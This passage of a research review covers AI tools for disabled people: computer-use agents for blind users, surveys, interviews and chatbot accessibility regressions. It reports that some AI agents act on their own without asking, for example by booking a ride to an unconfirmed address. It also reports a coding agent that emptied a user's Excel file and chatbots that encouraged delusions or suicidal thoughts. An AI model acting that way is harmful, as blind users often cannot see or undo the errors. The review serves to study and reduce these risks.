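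In tests of voice tools, participants should make their own requests instead of reading prompts. Researchers should count interruptions, check whether each answer addressed what the person meant, and report results for severely affected speakers separately. Groups should also be reasonably large, because even if all ten switch users in a study completed a task, the true failure rate among switch users could still be as high as about one in four.

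## Experiments with AI that operates the computer for blind users

A computer-use agent is an AI system that clicks, types and scrolls through websites and applications to carry out a task the user describes in words. Agents could also save switch users a lot of effort, but the main experiments involve people who are blind or have low vision. If an agent can operate a badly built page for them, the accessibility faults that inspectors find matter less.

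### The hopeful claim

The strongest argument for AI agents that operate the computer is that they could let blind users reach thousands of sites that nobody will ever fix, and only the agent's own interface would need to be accessible. Web developers have known for decades how to label a button, and many still don't do it. Even if a site is repaired next year, that doesn't help a blind person who needs to renew a parking permit today.

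In *Native Speakers*, Lamb (2026) adds that language models suit blind people because the models work in language. An agent could pick out what matters on a page, which screen reader users have to do themselves.

An agent could also supply information that an accessible page leaves out. TetraLogical's *Accessibility and the agentic web* (2025) describes a jumper on a British shop's website. The text gives the colour, neckline and material, but only the photos show whether the jumper is ribbed and how long it is. An agent that can interpret the photos could tell a blind buyer, though with the kinds of errors AI makes when it describes photos taken by blind people.

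### How an agent reads a page

An agent works in a loop. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, built one called OLLA that blind people can use with a screen reader. It works as follows:

1. OLLA takes a screenshot and collects a structured list of the controls in the window.
2. It sends both to an AI model, along with the user's command and the most recent steps.
3. The model returns one action, such as a click, with the name, type and position of the control.
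4. OLLA carries out the action, tells the user by sound, and starts again until the model returns "done".

The list of controls is the same kind of information that a screen reader uses. On a website, the browser builds this list from the page's code, which an agent can also read directly. Agents differ in how much they rely on the code, the list or the picture.

A badly built page can be unusable for both a screen reader user and an agent. If a delete button is just an unlabelled picture of a bin, a screen reader may find no button there, and neither may an agent that relies on the list of controls. An agent that uses the screenshot can see the bin, but it has to guess what the icon does and work out exactly where to click. Some pages also load content only after the user scrolls or opens a menu, and until then that content is in neither the list nor the screenshot.

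In September 2026, AudioEye, which sells accessibility services, tested how accessibility repairs affect AI agents. *AI agents promise digital independence, but what does the research actually show?* (A11y explained, 2026) reports that agents made 1,560 attempts at tasks on six websites. On the site with the most accessibility faults, they completed 31% of tasks before repairs and 96% afterwards. AudioEye has a commercial interest in this result, and the gain on an average site is probably smaller. But the result fits with how agents work, and it weakens the hopeful claim for the worst pages, where that claim matters most.

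### Two prototypes that beat the usual tools

*Conversational AI for Digital Accessibility*, by Esposito, Lanzilotti and colleagues in Italy, comes closest to a direct test of browsing by conversation. It compared a conversational prototype with screen readers in an experiment with 30 blind or low-vision participants. A11y explained reports that task success and user experience were better with the prototype.

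*Participatory Design for Creating Conversational Agents to Improve Web Accessibility*, an earlier paper from the same project by Costabile, Lanzilotti and colleagues, describes a prototype called ConWeb, which analyses a page's code and arranges the contents into a tree that the user can explore by asking questions. Under the team's 2024 plan for the comparison, each participant would use both ConWeb and a screen reader, in random order, on the website of the city of Bari. They would look for how to book an appointment online, which services people visit most, how to request an identity card and how to pay the waste tax, then fill in two questionnaires about each system.

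All four tasks involve finding information, and none required participants to book the appointment or pay the tax. If the final experiment kept these tasks, its results support using AI to find things on a complicated website, but they can't show that an agent can safely submit a form. ConWeb also reads the page's code, so its performance depends on how well the developer structured the page. In a first trial on three Wikipedia pages, which have a simple and regular structure, three of four participants completed the tasks.

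The second prototype, AskEase, is an add-on for the screen reader NVDA that leaves the user in control of the keyboard (Chen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026, *From Struggle to Success*). When the user asks for help, AskEase collects a screenshot, details of the active window and relevant software documentation. GPT-5 then writes a numbered list of keyboard steps, which the user can step through without leaving the document. If a step fails, the user can press another shortcut to also send GPT-5 a record of their recent key presses and what the screen reader read aloud.

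Twelve blind screen reader users, aged 21 to 44, tried AskEase in either Word or Excel, which they had used before but did not know well. Each person did two unfamiliar tasks with AskEase and two with their usual tools, with a limit of 20 minutes for each pair. The researchers varied the order.

Participants completed 18 of 24 tasks with AskEase and 6 of 24 with their usual tools. Everyone finished at least one task with AskEase, while eight finished none with their usual tools. On a seven-point workload questionnaire, AskEase lowered physical demand by 1.25 points, effort by 1.42 and frustration by 1.58. Chen and colleagues report no significant reduction in mental demand or time pressure.

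Much of the benefit probably came from information that users would otherwise have had to type. Eight participants used a general chatbot as their usual tool, and three used a search engine. Only two participants mentioned that they used a screen reader or asked for non-visual instructions, so the answers often relied on mouse clicks and visual descriptions. One woman forgot to name the program and got instructions for three or four different ones. A chatbot that received these facts automatically might close part of the gap. Most of the team worked at Microsoft Research, and the tests used Microsoft programs whose documentation the team had loaded into AskEase.

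Chen and colleagues ran a separate test on 45 tasks in 12 applications. Two of the researchers, both beginners with NVDA, followed the instructions with the screen off and completed 43 tasks. One of the failures was drawing a red circle in Paint, which required dragging the mouse, something an agent could perhaps have done for them.

The experiment's twelfth participant, a developer, did use an agent as his usual tool. He had a coding agent write a program for the two Excel tasks and finished both in under eight minutes without opening Excel. With AskEase, he completed only one in 20 minutes. But the coding agent had emptied the Excel file, and he could continue only after making a copy by hand. A less experienced user might not have known how to recover.

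### Three weeks of commands to OLLA

Kodandaram and colleagues gave OLLA to eight blind people, aged 24 to 68, who used it for three weeks on their own Windows computers. The participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 desktop applications, including Word, Excel, Zoom and Spotify. Four people then judged each attempt against the steps the task required.

GPT-5 completed 661 commands (52.5%), partly completed 431 (34.3%) and failed at 166 (13.2%). In the partly completed attempts, it completed an average of 68.3% of the necessary steps. It did best on commands that matched a single visible control, such as changing a font. Success ranged from 35% in OneNote to 65% in Calculator.

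The table shows the main kinds of failure. One attempt can appear in several rows.

| What went wrong | Example | GPT-5 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tried a control that was not there | Looked for "Protect Document" under the wrong tab | 147 of 597 unsuccessful |
| Missed an option behind a menu or dialog | Could set narrow margins but not custom ones | 128 of 597 |
| Followed a familiar procedure that did not fit | Used Word's steps in OneNote | 102 of 597 |
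| Chose the default despite the request | Inserted a standard pie chart, not a 3D one | 68 of 597 |
| Lost track of earlier steps | Could not return to the previous Excel sheet | 61 of 597 |
| Broke down between two applications | Copied a chart from Excel but did not paste it into Word | 44 of 597 |
| Got a formula or range wrong | Wrote an incomplete formula for an average | 35 of 597 |
| Dropped part of the request | Changed the font but not its size | 89 of 431 partly completed |
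| Stopped too early or kept going | Kept adding new Excel sheets | 76 of 431 |

GPT-5 also sometimes missed the last step, for instance by choosing PDF as the file format without pressing Save.

Kodandaram and colleagues later ran the same commands with four other models. Claude Sonnet completed 48.5% of them, which was not significantly different from GPT-5's rate, and the other three completed between 37.9% and 43.9%. Current models are newer and would probably do better.

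The 52.5% figure is less precise than 1,258 commands would suggest, because the commands came from only eight people and covered 304 different tasks. The researchers also encouraged participants to issue at least ten commands a day, so some commands may have been for tasks people would normally do themselves. Conversely, some participants avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on types of task that had already failed. The study also left out websites, so it does not show how well OLLA would work in an online shop.

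Agents can fail even when they have good information. Windows gave OLLA the names, types and positions of the controls, but GPT-5 still failed to finish almost half of the commands. Accessible design is therefore not enough to make an agent reliable, although AudioEye's test suggests that poor design makes agents less reliable.

Besides automation, interview participants wanted an agent to explain an unfamiliar screen, tell them what had changed or teach them the steps to do the task themselves next time. AskEase already does some of this. One participant wanted the agent "to ask me before clicking something important".

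### Mistakes the user cannot see

Suppose an agent chooses the wrong size when buying a jumper. A sighted shopper can glance at the basket before paying. A blind shopper may hear only that the order is complete, and the page where they could check it may be the same one they couldn't use without the agent. Agents are more useful on less accessible pages, but their work there is also harder to check.

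Sighted people can also watch an agent work and step in when it goes wrong. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (2026) reports that blind and low-vision users get very little accessible feedback from agents, so they can't easily follow the work or take over. An early error can then carry through to the end of the task. *Explainable AI For Blind And Low-vision Users* (2026) warns that one undetected error may have irreversible effects before the user gets any feedback.

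Small error rates add up over a long form. Suppose an agent fills in 12 fields and gets each one right 99% of the time, with mistakes independent of each other. Roughly one form in nine would contain a mistake (1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11%).

Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the problem lies in how developers design agents. They say developers assume that users can check the result quickly, correct mistakes with little effort and see what the agent sees. None of these assumptions reliably holds for blind users. An agent may also act alone when it should ask, for example by booking a ride to an unconfirmed address, or interrupt with questions when little is at stake.

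Hu and colleagues base their argument on 778 instances of assistance, 100 of which involved reading and navigating digital interfaces. A11y explained calls these instances "real-world", but the team drew them from 417 research publications. The instances therefore show which tasks researchers have studied, not how often agents fail at them.

Hu and colleagues also reject the idea that more capable general-purpose agents will eventually solve the problem, because greater autonomy and confidence can make errors harder for blind users to catch. This is only partly convincing, because a better agent would make fewer mistakes, and at some error rate a blind user might reasonably stop checking, as people do with calculators. But users would need to know the agent's error rate on their own kind of task, and neither the Bari plan nor the AskEase and OLLA tests involved real purchases or official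 forms. In the OLLA study, annotators judged the outcomes, so the success rate doesn't show how many failures the participants noticed.

Asking for approval is the most obvious safeguard. According to A11y explained, Meta says its Muse agent requests approval for sensitive actions such as sending emails and making purchases. But if the agent repeats the original request ("Buy the black jumper in medium?"), the user may unknowingly approve an order for a large. The agent should read out the item, size, price and address shown on the checkout page, though it could still misread them. The shop's confirmation email offers a separate check, if the user can still cancel.

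### Whether agents excuse companies

Critics worry that companies will stop fixing their websites if they think agents will deal with the problem. They have made a similar complaint about accessibility overlays, scripts that try to repair a page automatically when someone opens it. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that overlays can interfere with screen readers and falsely reassure companies that they comply with the rules. AskEase leaves the original interface unchanged, and Chen and colleagues still urge developers to follow accessibility guidelines.

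The reply is that disabled people need access now. *Band-aid accessibility*, a November 2026 article by the accessibility specialist Eggert, makes both points about disabled people who use AI coding tools to build accessible software for themselves. Eggert does not fault anyone who removes a barrier this way, and notes that years of begging companies have often led to nothing. But he fears that companies will put off accessibility work because users can fix problems themselves, that the separate versions will fall behind, and that disabled people will pay for the tools. The same concerns apply to AI agents that operate the computer for blind users.

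These positions are compatible, since one is about what users should feel free to do and the other is about what companies owe them. People disagree about whether the first will weaken the second, and none of the experiments measured what companies do. For now, companies that want agents to complete purchases on their sites have a new reason to label their buttons and forms, though that reason could fade if agents become able to work from pictures of the page alone.

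Making a site work for agents meets only some of disabled people's needs. An agent can use a named button even if its text has too little contrast, the keyboard can't reach it, or the instructions are hard to understand. A company could therefore make its site work well for agents and still shut out disabled people who want to use it themselves.

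## Surveys comparing disabled and nondisabled users

Asking disabled and nondisabled people the same questions can show which problems are specific to disability, but most studies of disabled users have no comparison group. Between July and October 2025, the American Foundation for the Blind, a US non-profit, surveyed 1,070 people who had a disability or health condition and 665 who did not, using the same questions for both groups. It published the general results in March 2026. In August, Hanuschock and Silverman (2026) analysed the answers about image descriptions and captions more closely in *Innovation for Access*.

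### Who took part and what counted as AI

Any adult living in the United States could volunteer for the survey. Arielle Silverman, the foundation's research director, described the process in *FSCast #261* (2025), a podcast from Freedom Scientific, the maker of JAWS. Volunteers filled in a short form, and staff checked it to keep out bots and scammers before sending them the link. Volunteers could also give their answers to a researcher or use American Sign Language. Respondents could win one of 20 gift cards worth $50. Silverman told listeners the survey needed many more nondisabled people.

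About 84% of the volunteers were employed, and 40% had a master's degree or a doctorate, far more than among US adults in general. The disabled group included 524 people with a chronic health condition, 460 with a mental health condition and 368 blind or low-vision (BLV) people, but only 159 with a physical disability, 31 with a speech disability and nine with an intellectual disability. Respondents could choose more than one category. Figures for "disabled users" therefore mostly describe people who can probably see the screen and use a mouse.

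The survey defined AI as "technology that can think, learn, and make decisions on its own". This covered voice assistants, driverless cars and automated job tests as well as chatbots, which means many of the headline findings are not about generative AI tools. The table lists the main uses separately. The figures for descriptions and captions come from the August counts.

| Use | Disabled | Nondisabled | Does it involve generative AI tools? |
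|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and taking notes | 58% | 64% | Mostly. ChatGPT, Gemini and Grammarly were the most common |
| Describing images or reading print | 43% | 25% | Largely, but the question also covered older apps that read text aloud |
| Therapy or mental health support | 9% | 7% | Yes, including general chatbots |
| Automatic captions | 49% | 47% | No, this is speech recognition |
| Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa | about 88% | about 88% | Mostly not |

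Disabled and nondisabled people used the tools for similar writing tasks and about equally often. Among all users, 45% said AI saved them a lot of time and 41% said it saved them a little. Blind and low-vision users were somewhat more likely than sighted users to call it extremely helpful (55% versus 47%). Some disabled students also valued a chatbot's patience. One student who had trouble focusing liked having a tutor who "never tires of helping explain something to me".

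### Harm from wrong descriptions

The researchers asked users of each kind of tool whether it had ever made a mistake that hurt them or made their life harder.

| Tool | Group | Users | Reported harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image descriptions | BLV | 290 | 61 | 21% |
| Image descriptions | Sighted, with other disabilities | 168 | 14 | 8% |
| Image descriptions | Nondisabled | 164 | 15 | 9% |
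| Captions | Deaf or hard of hearing | 54 | 13 | 24% |
| Captions | Hearing, with other disabilities | 473 | 57 | 12% |
| Captions | Nondisabled | 315 | 14 | 4% |

The percentages here are calculated from the counts, because two that Hanuschock and Silverman print do not match their own numbers: 9% for sighted disabled users of descriptions and 15% for hearing disabled users of captions. The number of disabled people harmed by descriptions is 91 in the March report and 75 in the August analysis. For the August analysis, the researchers removed 73 people whose later answers showed that they did not use such tools, but this may not explain the whole difference.

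Blind and low-vision (BLV) users reported harm from a wrong description about 2.3 times as often as nondisabled users. Even if the respondents had been a random sample, the true ratio could lie between about 1.4 and 3.9. Sighted people with other disabilities reported harm about as often as nondisabled people, which suggests that the difference comes from sight loss rather than disability in general.

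About 51% of BLV users also used descriptions at least once a day, compared with 9% of sighted users. Because the question asked whether a mistake had *ever* caused harm, frequent users had more chances to say yes. If daily users got seven descriptions a week, weekly users one, and everyone else one a month, BLV users got nearly four times as many as sighted users but reported harm only 2.4 times as often. By this rough estimate, a single description was no more likely to lead to reported harm for a BLV user than for a sighted user, and may have been less likely. Experienced users may take better photos and know when to be careful, or they may never find out about some mistakes.

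The stakes were probably higher for BLV users too. About 93% of them used the tools to read text, compared with 60% of sighted users. One BLV respondent asked an AI tool how to use a skin medicine that came in a tube, and it replied "chew 4 tablets 2 times per day". Another used AI to read and complete tax forms that did not work with a screen reader, and it gave information that would have led to serious mistakes on the tax return.

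Both people discovered the error. The person with the medicine could tell because a tube of cream contains no tablets, but an instruction to apply the cream four times a day instead of two would have sounded reasonable. The taxpayer found out only by checking with another person. Respondents can report only harm that they have noticed and traced to the tool, so the 21% is probably too low.

A BLV applicant taking an online job test had to reason from pictures, so they used ChatGPT through Siri to find out what the pictures showed. The descriptions kept changing. The applicant did not get the job and thought the inconsistent descriptions might have contributed, but could not confirm this.

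### Why descriptions got better ratings than captions

BLV users reported the most harm from descriptions, but disabled users as a whole were more likely than nondisabled users to call descriptions mostly or extremely accurate (about 68% versus 59%). Disabled users were less likely to call captions mostly accurate (50% versus 59%).

The American Foundation for the Blind suggests that disabled people can detect errors in captions more easily than errors in descriptions. For an earlier study, it consulted a panel of 32 experts, who predicted that AI would describe pictures with mistakes its users would not notice.

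This explanation does not work well for captions. Of the 527 disabled people who used captions, 473 could hear, so they could compare the captions with the speech as nondisabled people could. They still reported harm 2.7 times as often. They may depend on captions more, for instance because they have trouble concentrating on speech, and so be harmed more when the captions are wrong. Disabled users were also more likely to say that human-made captions were better than AI captions (67% against 60%), so they may have judged AI captions by a higher standard.

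Deaf users pose another problem for the explanation. If people overrate whatever they cannot check, deaf users should overrate captions, since they cannot hear the errors. Perhaps they do not, because a misheard word often turns a sentence into nonsense, while a wrong image description usually reads smoothly. The published ratings don't show whether this is so, because they combine deaf users with the much larger group of disabled people who can hear.

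For image descriptions, unnoticed errors are a more convincing explanation. BLV people made up 290 of the 458 disabled users, and the VisionPal diary study suggests that such users miss some errors. But there are other possible reasons for the gap:

- Some nondisabled respondents used AI descriptions to make material accessible to others. They had the picture in front of them and a reason to check the text against it, so they may have been unusually critical.
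- People who got poor results may have stopped using the tools and dropped out of the ratings. This seems less likely for people with no good alternative, such as the reluctant users in Johnson and colleagues' focus groups.
- BLV users may have been rating different tasks, since they read text and identified objects more often than sighted users did.
- Chance may have played a part, since a nine-point gap is only just large enough to be statistically significant with groups of this size.

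The foundation could test its explanation with the data it already has. If unnoticed errors explain the gap, sighted disabled people should rate descriptions about as low as nondisabled people do, and only BLV users should rate them higher. A stronger test would have all three groups rate the same descriptions, some with known errors.

### Learning to use AI and being misheard

About 10% of disabled respondents had faced an accessibility barrier while learning to use AI, compared with 4% of nondisabled respondents. Another 10.5% of disabled and 6.2% of nondisabled respondents were unsure. The most common barriers were inaccessible videos, training that was too hard to understand, and training that required a mouse. One teacher or school employee who was blind or had low vision could not follow a course because the trainer showed everything on a screen at the front of the room. A respondent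 with autism and ADHD described the technical documentation as "a wall of text".

These figures concern learning to use AI, not using it. *Expanding the Evidence Base* (Baguhn, 2025), a set of slides shown while the survey was still open, reports that 13% of respondents had tried tools and found them inaccessible. That is closer to what the chatbot inspections measured, but the slides did not separate disabled from nondisabled people.

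About 11% of all respondents in each group (121 disabled and 76 nondisabled people) reported that a voice assistant's mistake had hurt them or made their lives harder. Assistants had called former partners and emergency services by mistake, and one had sent profanity to a user's colleague.

The American Foundation for the Blind reports that being misheard was especially difficult for people with speech disabilities, people who are deaf or hard of hearing, and people with strong accents. Some had to change how they spoke or fake an accent. One person who stutters wanted more time to speak because the assistant, like ChatGPT's older voice mode, treated a long pause as the end of the turn. The survey included only 31 people with speech disabilities, so even a very high rate of being misheard among them would barely change the average for disabled respondents.

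### Privacy when AI reads the mail

The researchers asked people who used image descriptions to choose between an AI tool and a human reader for private information. If the tool did not save or share the images, 60% preferred the AI tool, with no difference between disabled and nondisabled users. If it shared the images with a technology company, 17% of disabled users and 28% of nondisabled users preferred it.

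Responses to the two scenarios suggest that the preference for AI in private matters, which Garg and colleagues also found, depends on what people believe happens to their photos. They also contradict the assumption that disabled people will readily give up privacy for access, at least when the loss of privacy is explicit. When all respondents weighed privacy against independence and efficiency in general terms, disabled people were slightly less likely to put privacy first (36% versus 43%).

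These choices were hypothetical. In practice, a blind person with an urgent letter and nobody nearby to read it may use a tool that shares the photo, or may not know whether it does. For technical support involving an account number, 75% of disabled and 69% of nondisabled respondents would prefer a person to a chatbot.

### Chatbots as therapists

About 140 respondents had used AI for therapy or mental health support, some of them with general chatbots. They valued its constant availability, anonymity and low cost. One person with physical and mental health disabilities felt less judged by a bot and called the experience "liberating". Of those who had also seen a human therapist, 43% found AI less helpful, 29% found it more helpful and 14% rated the two equally.

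The harms ranged from stock replies to dangerous advice. Four respondents raised safety problems, including AI tools suggesting a diet to someone with an eating disorder and supporting psychotic delusions or suicidal thoughts. Some of these were concerns about what could happen, so fewer than four respondents may have been harmed. In another case, a respondent with several disabilities complained to a chatbot about chronic health problems, and it asked whether they had heard of the death positivity movement, which encourages people to talk openly about death. The respondent called this an insult.

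The small share, four out of about 140, is a poor measure of the risk. A person whose delusions a chatbot has encouraged may not recognise that as harm, and someone in a crisis is unlikely to fill in a survey.

### People the survey missed

The foundation's call for participants, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is transforming the way we live, work, and connect* (2025), welcomed people "whether you are an experienced user or not". But the published results describe people who use AI at least occasionally, and respondents skipped questions about kinds of AI they did not use. A blind person who had given up on a chatbot because its buttons were unlabeled might therefore never have reported the problem.

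For example, suppose 100 disabled people try a chatbot, 20 meet a barrier, and half of those give up. A survey of the remaining 90 users would find ten who had met a barrier, or 11%, when the true figure was 20%. Worse barriers would drive more people away, so the survey would understate the problem even more.

The Australian Internet Usage Survey avoids part of this problem. *Australia is facing an ‘AI divide’, new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) reports that its 2024 questions on generative AI covered more than 5,500 adults, including people who had never used the internet. Overall, 45.6% had recently used a generative AI tool. Among people with disability, the share was about a third, according to ADM+S Centre's *Digital divide narrows but gaps remain for Australians as GenAI use surges* (2025).

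Inaccessible design may explain some of that gap, but so may age and money. Only 15.5% of Australians aged 65 to 74 had used the tools, and disability is more common among older people. In the Australian Digital Inclusion Index (2025), which draws on the same survey, people with disability scored 13.1 points below the national average of 70.3 on internet affordability. They were also more likely to have only a mobile connection (14.3% against 9.7%). The published figures do not show how many disabled people tried a tool and gave up, so they cannot be used to separate these causes.

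British comparisons are more limited. In a Business Disability Forum poll of disabled adults, 40% thought involving disabled people in design, development and testing was key to making AI products more accessible (McIvor, 2026), and one in five did not think AI products could help disabled people. IT Brief UK compares the 40% figure with a separate survey of 2,000 UK adults, in which 34% said involving disabled people in design and development would make AI more accessible. These are opinions about AI in general, and the poll does not show how many respondents had met a barrier or acted on a wrong answer.

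## Interviews and user reports from work and daily life

Surveys such as the American Foundation for the Blind's can show how many people AI has helped or harmed. Interviewers can also ask people what they used it for, what extra work it caused and why they kept using a tool they did not trust. Several research teams have conducted such interviews since 2024, mostly with people in the United States.

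### Seven focus groups

Johnson and colleagues recruited 20 participants through four community organisations and spoke to them on Zoom in groups of two to five. Each group included people with different disabilities, including blindness, deafness, chronic illness and neurodivergence. The names below are pseudonyms.

Many of the gains came where other people had not helped, or had made help unpleasant. Amy, who is deaf, used AI to transcribe Zoom sessions because her school provided no transcription, and thought she might otherwise have had to retake the course. Thomas, who has lost his sight, used to photograph the same thing repeatedly without knowing what was wrong, until he learned from Be My AI that his thumb was covering the camera. Nicole, a blind designer, could produce visual prototypes with AI after years of being unable to. A professor had shouted at Lex, who is neurodivergent,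 over an unprofessional email. Lex now writes emails naturally and uses ChatGPT to make them professional, much as some autistic users do.

Some participants preferred software to people for reasons other than accuracy. Ethan, who is deafblind, often has to put helpers at ease about his equipment first. Kim, who has chronic fatigue and dyslexia, appreciated human help but said it made her "feel more disabled".

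Participants also took on work that other users could skip. Amy, who had no paid work, kept reaching the limits of free ChatGPT. Nicole sent a chatbot a screenshot of a form and asked which items were selected. Although she had told it she was blind, it answered that the selected items were the ones with red check marks. This answer would probably have passed an accuracy test.

Kim checks a chatbot's answers by asking her doctor almost the same question. She can do this without mentioning AI, but it uses up part of a short appointment. Lex pointed out that people with little energy may have to skip checking, so those who most need to save effort may also be the most exposed to errors.

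Fran, who has gastrointestinal and psychological disabilities, called AI "a means to an end" in an inaccessible world. Emory, who has long COVID and ADHD, distrusted it but had trouble finding work and needed help to sound the way employers expected. Johnson and colleagues conclude that no participant trusted the tools unconditionally, but the evidence for this is weaker in Kim's case. She said she trusted them because she used them every day. The researchers interpreted this as necessity, but she may have found them reliable.

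Three participants did not use generative AI. Sophia, who has severe hearing loss, objected to its energy and water use and to the companies' secrecy. Bond, who has a breathing disorder, feared misuse of his personal information. Jasmine, whose main language is American Sign Language, feared that a company could copy her voice, and she found tools built around speech and text awkward to use. Reasons like hers make it hard to separate choice from exclusion, because nobody has offered her a tool that understands signing, and she might refuse one if they did.

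### Blind software professionals

*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (Cha, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews conducted between May 2024 and February 2025 with 39 blind and low-vision people who work in software. All 39 had used generative AI, and roughly three in five used it daily.

Some screen reader users have used generative AI for programming, as sighted colleagues do, and to reach material their screen readers handled badly. One man used to spend a day checking a thousand lines of code character by character to find an error. Now he pastes the code into ChatGPT, which might identify a missing bracket on line 998. Another user turned to AI in design reviews, where colleagues discuss pictures of a planned screen.

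AI also changed participants' relations with colleagues and clients. One participant called it "the colleague that doesn't get annoyed at me". Another had lost contracts after telling clients that he was blind, and AI made it easier for him not to mention his blindness.

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, suggests code while the user is typing. Sighted programmers can ignore a suggestion and carry on, but with the default settings, screen reader users heard a beep and then the suggestion, which interrupted whatever the screen reader was already saying. Some participants turned features off, and others asked their questions on a separate web page so that they got answers only when they wanted them.

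Participants used AI partly to avoid having to keep asking sighted colleagues for help, but often only a sighted colleague could tell them whether the AI's description of a diagram was right. They had to either ask, and lose much of the benefit, or risk passing on an error under their own name. Some also felt that they used AI for riskier tasks than their colleagues did. One used it to analyse error logs, and worried that sighted colleagues would read the logs themselves and that a missed mistake would make him "look stupid".

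Not using AI was risky too. One participant had watched sighted developers produce large amounts of code with Cursor, an AI code editor that he found inaccessible, and wondered what he was missing. Another could not use the chatbot his company had built for its staff. Eight participants worked or had worked for companies that banned generative AI, and five of them had used it secretly. A ban on AI applies to everyone, but it may take away a blind employee's only quick way to read a chart posted during a meeting.

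### What the code records show

The interviewees said AI made them faster. But Sesari and colleagues found little sign of this when they compared disabled developers' activity on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, before and after Copilot became free on 18 December 2024.

Finding disabled developers by searching their profiles was difficult. The search word "ADD", for attention deficit disorder, matched 297 active users, but none of the 51 profiles the researchers checked used it in that sense. Many contained the prompt "Add a bio". After dropping the term and checking the remaining profiles by hand, the team had 199 disabled developers and a comparison group of 70 whose profiles did not clearly state a disability.

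The table shows the median change for each group. A commit is a saved set of changes to the code, and the last column is the number of lines added plus lines removed.

| Word in profile | Developers | Change in commits | Change in lines modified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 61 | −21 | +3,412 |
| Disabled | 45 | −8 | +3,097 |
| Autism | 22 | −8 | +2,019 |
| ASD (autism spectrum disorder) | 21 | −10 | +463 |
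| AuDHD (autism and ADHD) | 15 | +20 | −356 |
| Blind | 14 | −54 | +5,438.5 |
| Deaf | 13 | −22 | −1,220 |
| Comparison group | 70 | −3.5 | −1,882.5 |

Of these changes, only the rise in lines modified among people who called themselves "disabled" was statistically significant after the team corrected for the number of tests. The changes did not differ significantly between the broader disability groups and the comparison group. The figures for blind developers are the most relevant to Cha and colleagues' findings, but they come from only 14 people, so even a large effect could have gone undetected.

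The study's design also makes an effect hard to detect. The researchers could not see who used Copilot, and some developers may have paid for it before it became free. Only 17% of the disabled developers and 20% of the comparison group mentioned any AI tool in their commit messages, though real use was probably higher. The researchers also required a minimum level of activity in both periods, which would have excluded developers who quit programming because the new tools were inaccessible and those who started because of the tools.

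The researchers removed people from the disabled sample if their profiles mentioned a disability only tentatively, such as "potentially ADHD". Some of these people may have ended up in the comparison group, which would weaken the comparison.

Even an accurate count of commits would miss much of what the interviewees valued. Someone who finds a missing bracket in a minute instead of a day may still make one commit, and the code won't show that they found it without asking a colleague. The interviewees may also have overestimated their own speed. Sesari and colleagues cite a Norwegian study in which programmers felt more productive with AI although their recorded activity did not rise significantly. Timing blind programmers on similar tasks with and without an assistant would help distinguish between these explanations.

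### When an update removes access

A regression is a fault that an update introduces into something that used to work. Web chatbot users are especially exposed to regressions because they can't stay on the old version when the company updates the site. A mouse user may notice only that a menu has moved, but a screen reader user may have memorised a key sequence that depends on the order and names of the buttons. The update can make that sequence useless even if every button still has a label.

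Cha and colleagues' participants reported that buttons repeatedly gained and lost labels. One said that users had to "re-learn how to use the tools" after each update. Another found one tool so bad at first that he had "zero interest in going back" to see whether it had improved. A fault can therefore keep people away even after the company has fixed it.

On 12 July 2026, a user called Darren12 described faults he had noticed in ChatGPT since OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6. He posted in *Serious accessibility regressions in ChatGPT with VoiceOver and NVDA*, a thread on AppleVis, a website for blind and low-vision people. He wrote that on the ChatGPT website, the screen reader NVDA read out menu options such as Deep Research as if they were plain text. Pressing Enter or Space on one often turned on the microphone instead. He also reported that VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, could not reliably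 reach the camera control in the iPhone app.

Three other users reported some of the same problems, though nobody specifically confirmed the iPhone fault. One confirmed that NVDA read the options correctly but that pressing Enter did nothing or activated something else. Another user proposed making NVDA simulate a mouse click, which worked for Darren12. This suggests that the menu still responded to a mouse but not to the usual screen reader commands. An inspector who checked only whether the options had names would have passed the menu.

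Darren12 wondered whether OpenAI was replacing the features with a new option called "Work". That could explain why options were missing, but not why selecting an option turned on the microphone. In the new ChatGPT app for Windows, NVDA could not detect the menu, and simulated clicks did not help.

Darren12 sent OpenAI a bug report through the chat but doubted it would have much effect. Another user asked how to file one. Some of Cha and colleagues' participants had also struggled to reach the company, and one could not find a contact form for problems with its website. OpenAI had not replied in the AppleVis thread by 22 July, but it does not run that forum, so this does not show whether it acted on the report.

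Updates also bring improvements. Cha and colleagues' participants complained that ChatGPT had no headings between answers, but Leporini and colleagues found such headings in their 2025 inspection. Participants in *More Than Just Access*, an interview study of 19 blind and low-vision people, were more willing to put up with the remaining barriers because access had improved. This tolerance makes sense for someone using a chatbot at home, but overall improvement does not help an employee who has a deadline just after an update makes the tool harder to use.

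### Telling a chatbot about a disability

Disabled users often get better answers if they mention their disability. Most of Johnson and colleagues' participants worried less about sharing this than their address or income. Kim did not think AI could help her unless it knew about her disability.

For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about disclosing their disabilities to chatbots. Many told the chatbot what they needed instead of naming a condition. One blind participant asked it to leave out asterisks, and a wheelchair user mentioned the wheelchair but never the diagnosis. Participants named a condition mainly when they had a medical question or expected that naming it would save them a long explanation.

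Naming a condition did not always lead an assistant to take it into account. One participant, who cannot stand, had told an assistant that they had spinal muscular atrophy, which weakens the muscles, but it still warned them not to stand up too quickly. Another had described their muscular dystrophy, and when they later said they felt unwell, the assistant suggested getting up and taking a walk.

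Whether participants found it easier to share personal information with a chatbot than with a person depended on whether they thought mainly of the assistant or of the company storing the conversation. Six of the 12 thought mainly of the assistant, which they felt would not judge them. One of them had told taxi-app drivers about being blind, and the drivers had cancelled the ride. Three others thought mainly of the company and said less. Taheri and colleagues suggest that this helps explain the American Foundation for the Blind's finding that far fewer people preferred AI for private documents if a technology company would receive the images. The distinction is plausible, but two of the three cautious participants were also among the lightest users, so inexperience may account for some of their caution.

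ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now also have memory features that carry facts from one conversation into later ones. Seven of the 12 participants welcomed this because it saved them from explaining their needs again. This makes chatbots more accessible to people who type slowly.

But the stored facts also turned up where they did not belong:

- One participant had mentioned that caregivers prepared things for them in the morning. The assistant then ended every suggestion to drink water before bed with a reminder to have the caregivers loosen the bottle cap, even when no caregiver was there.
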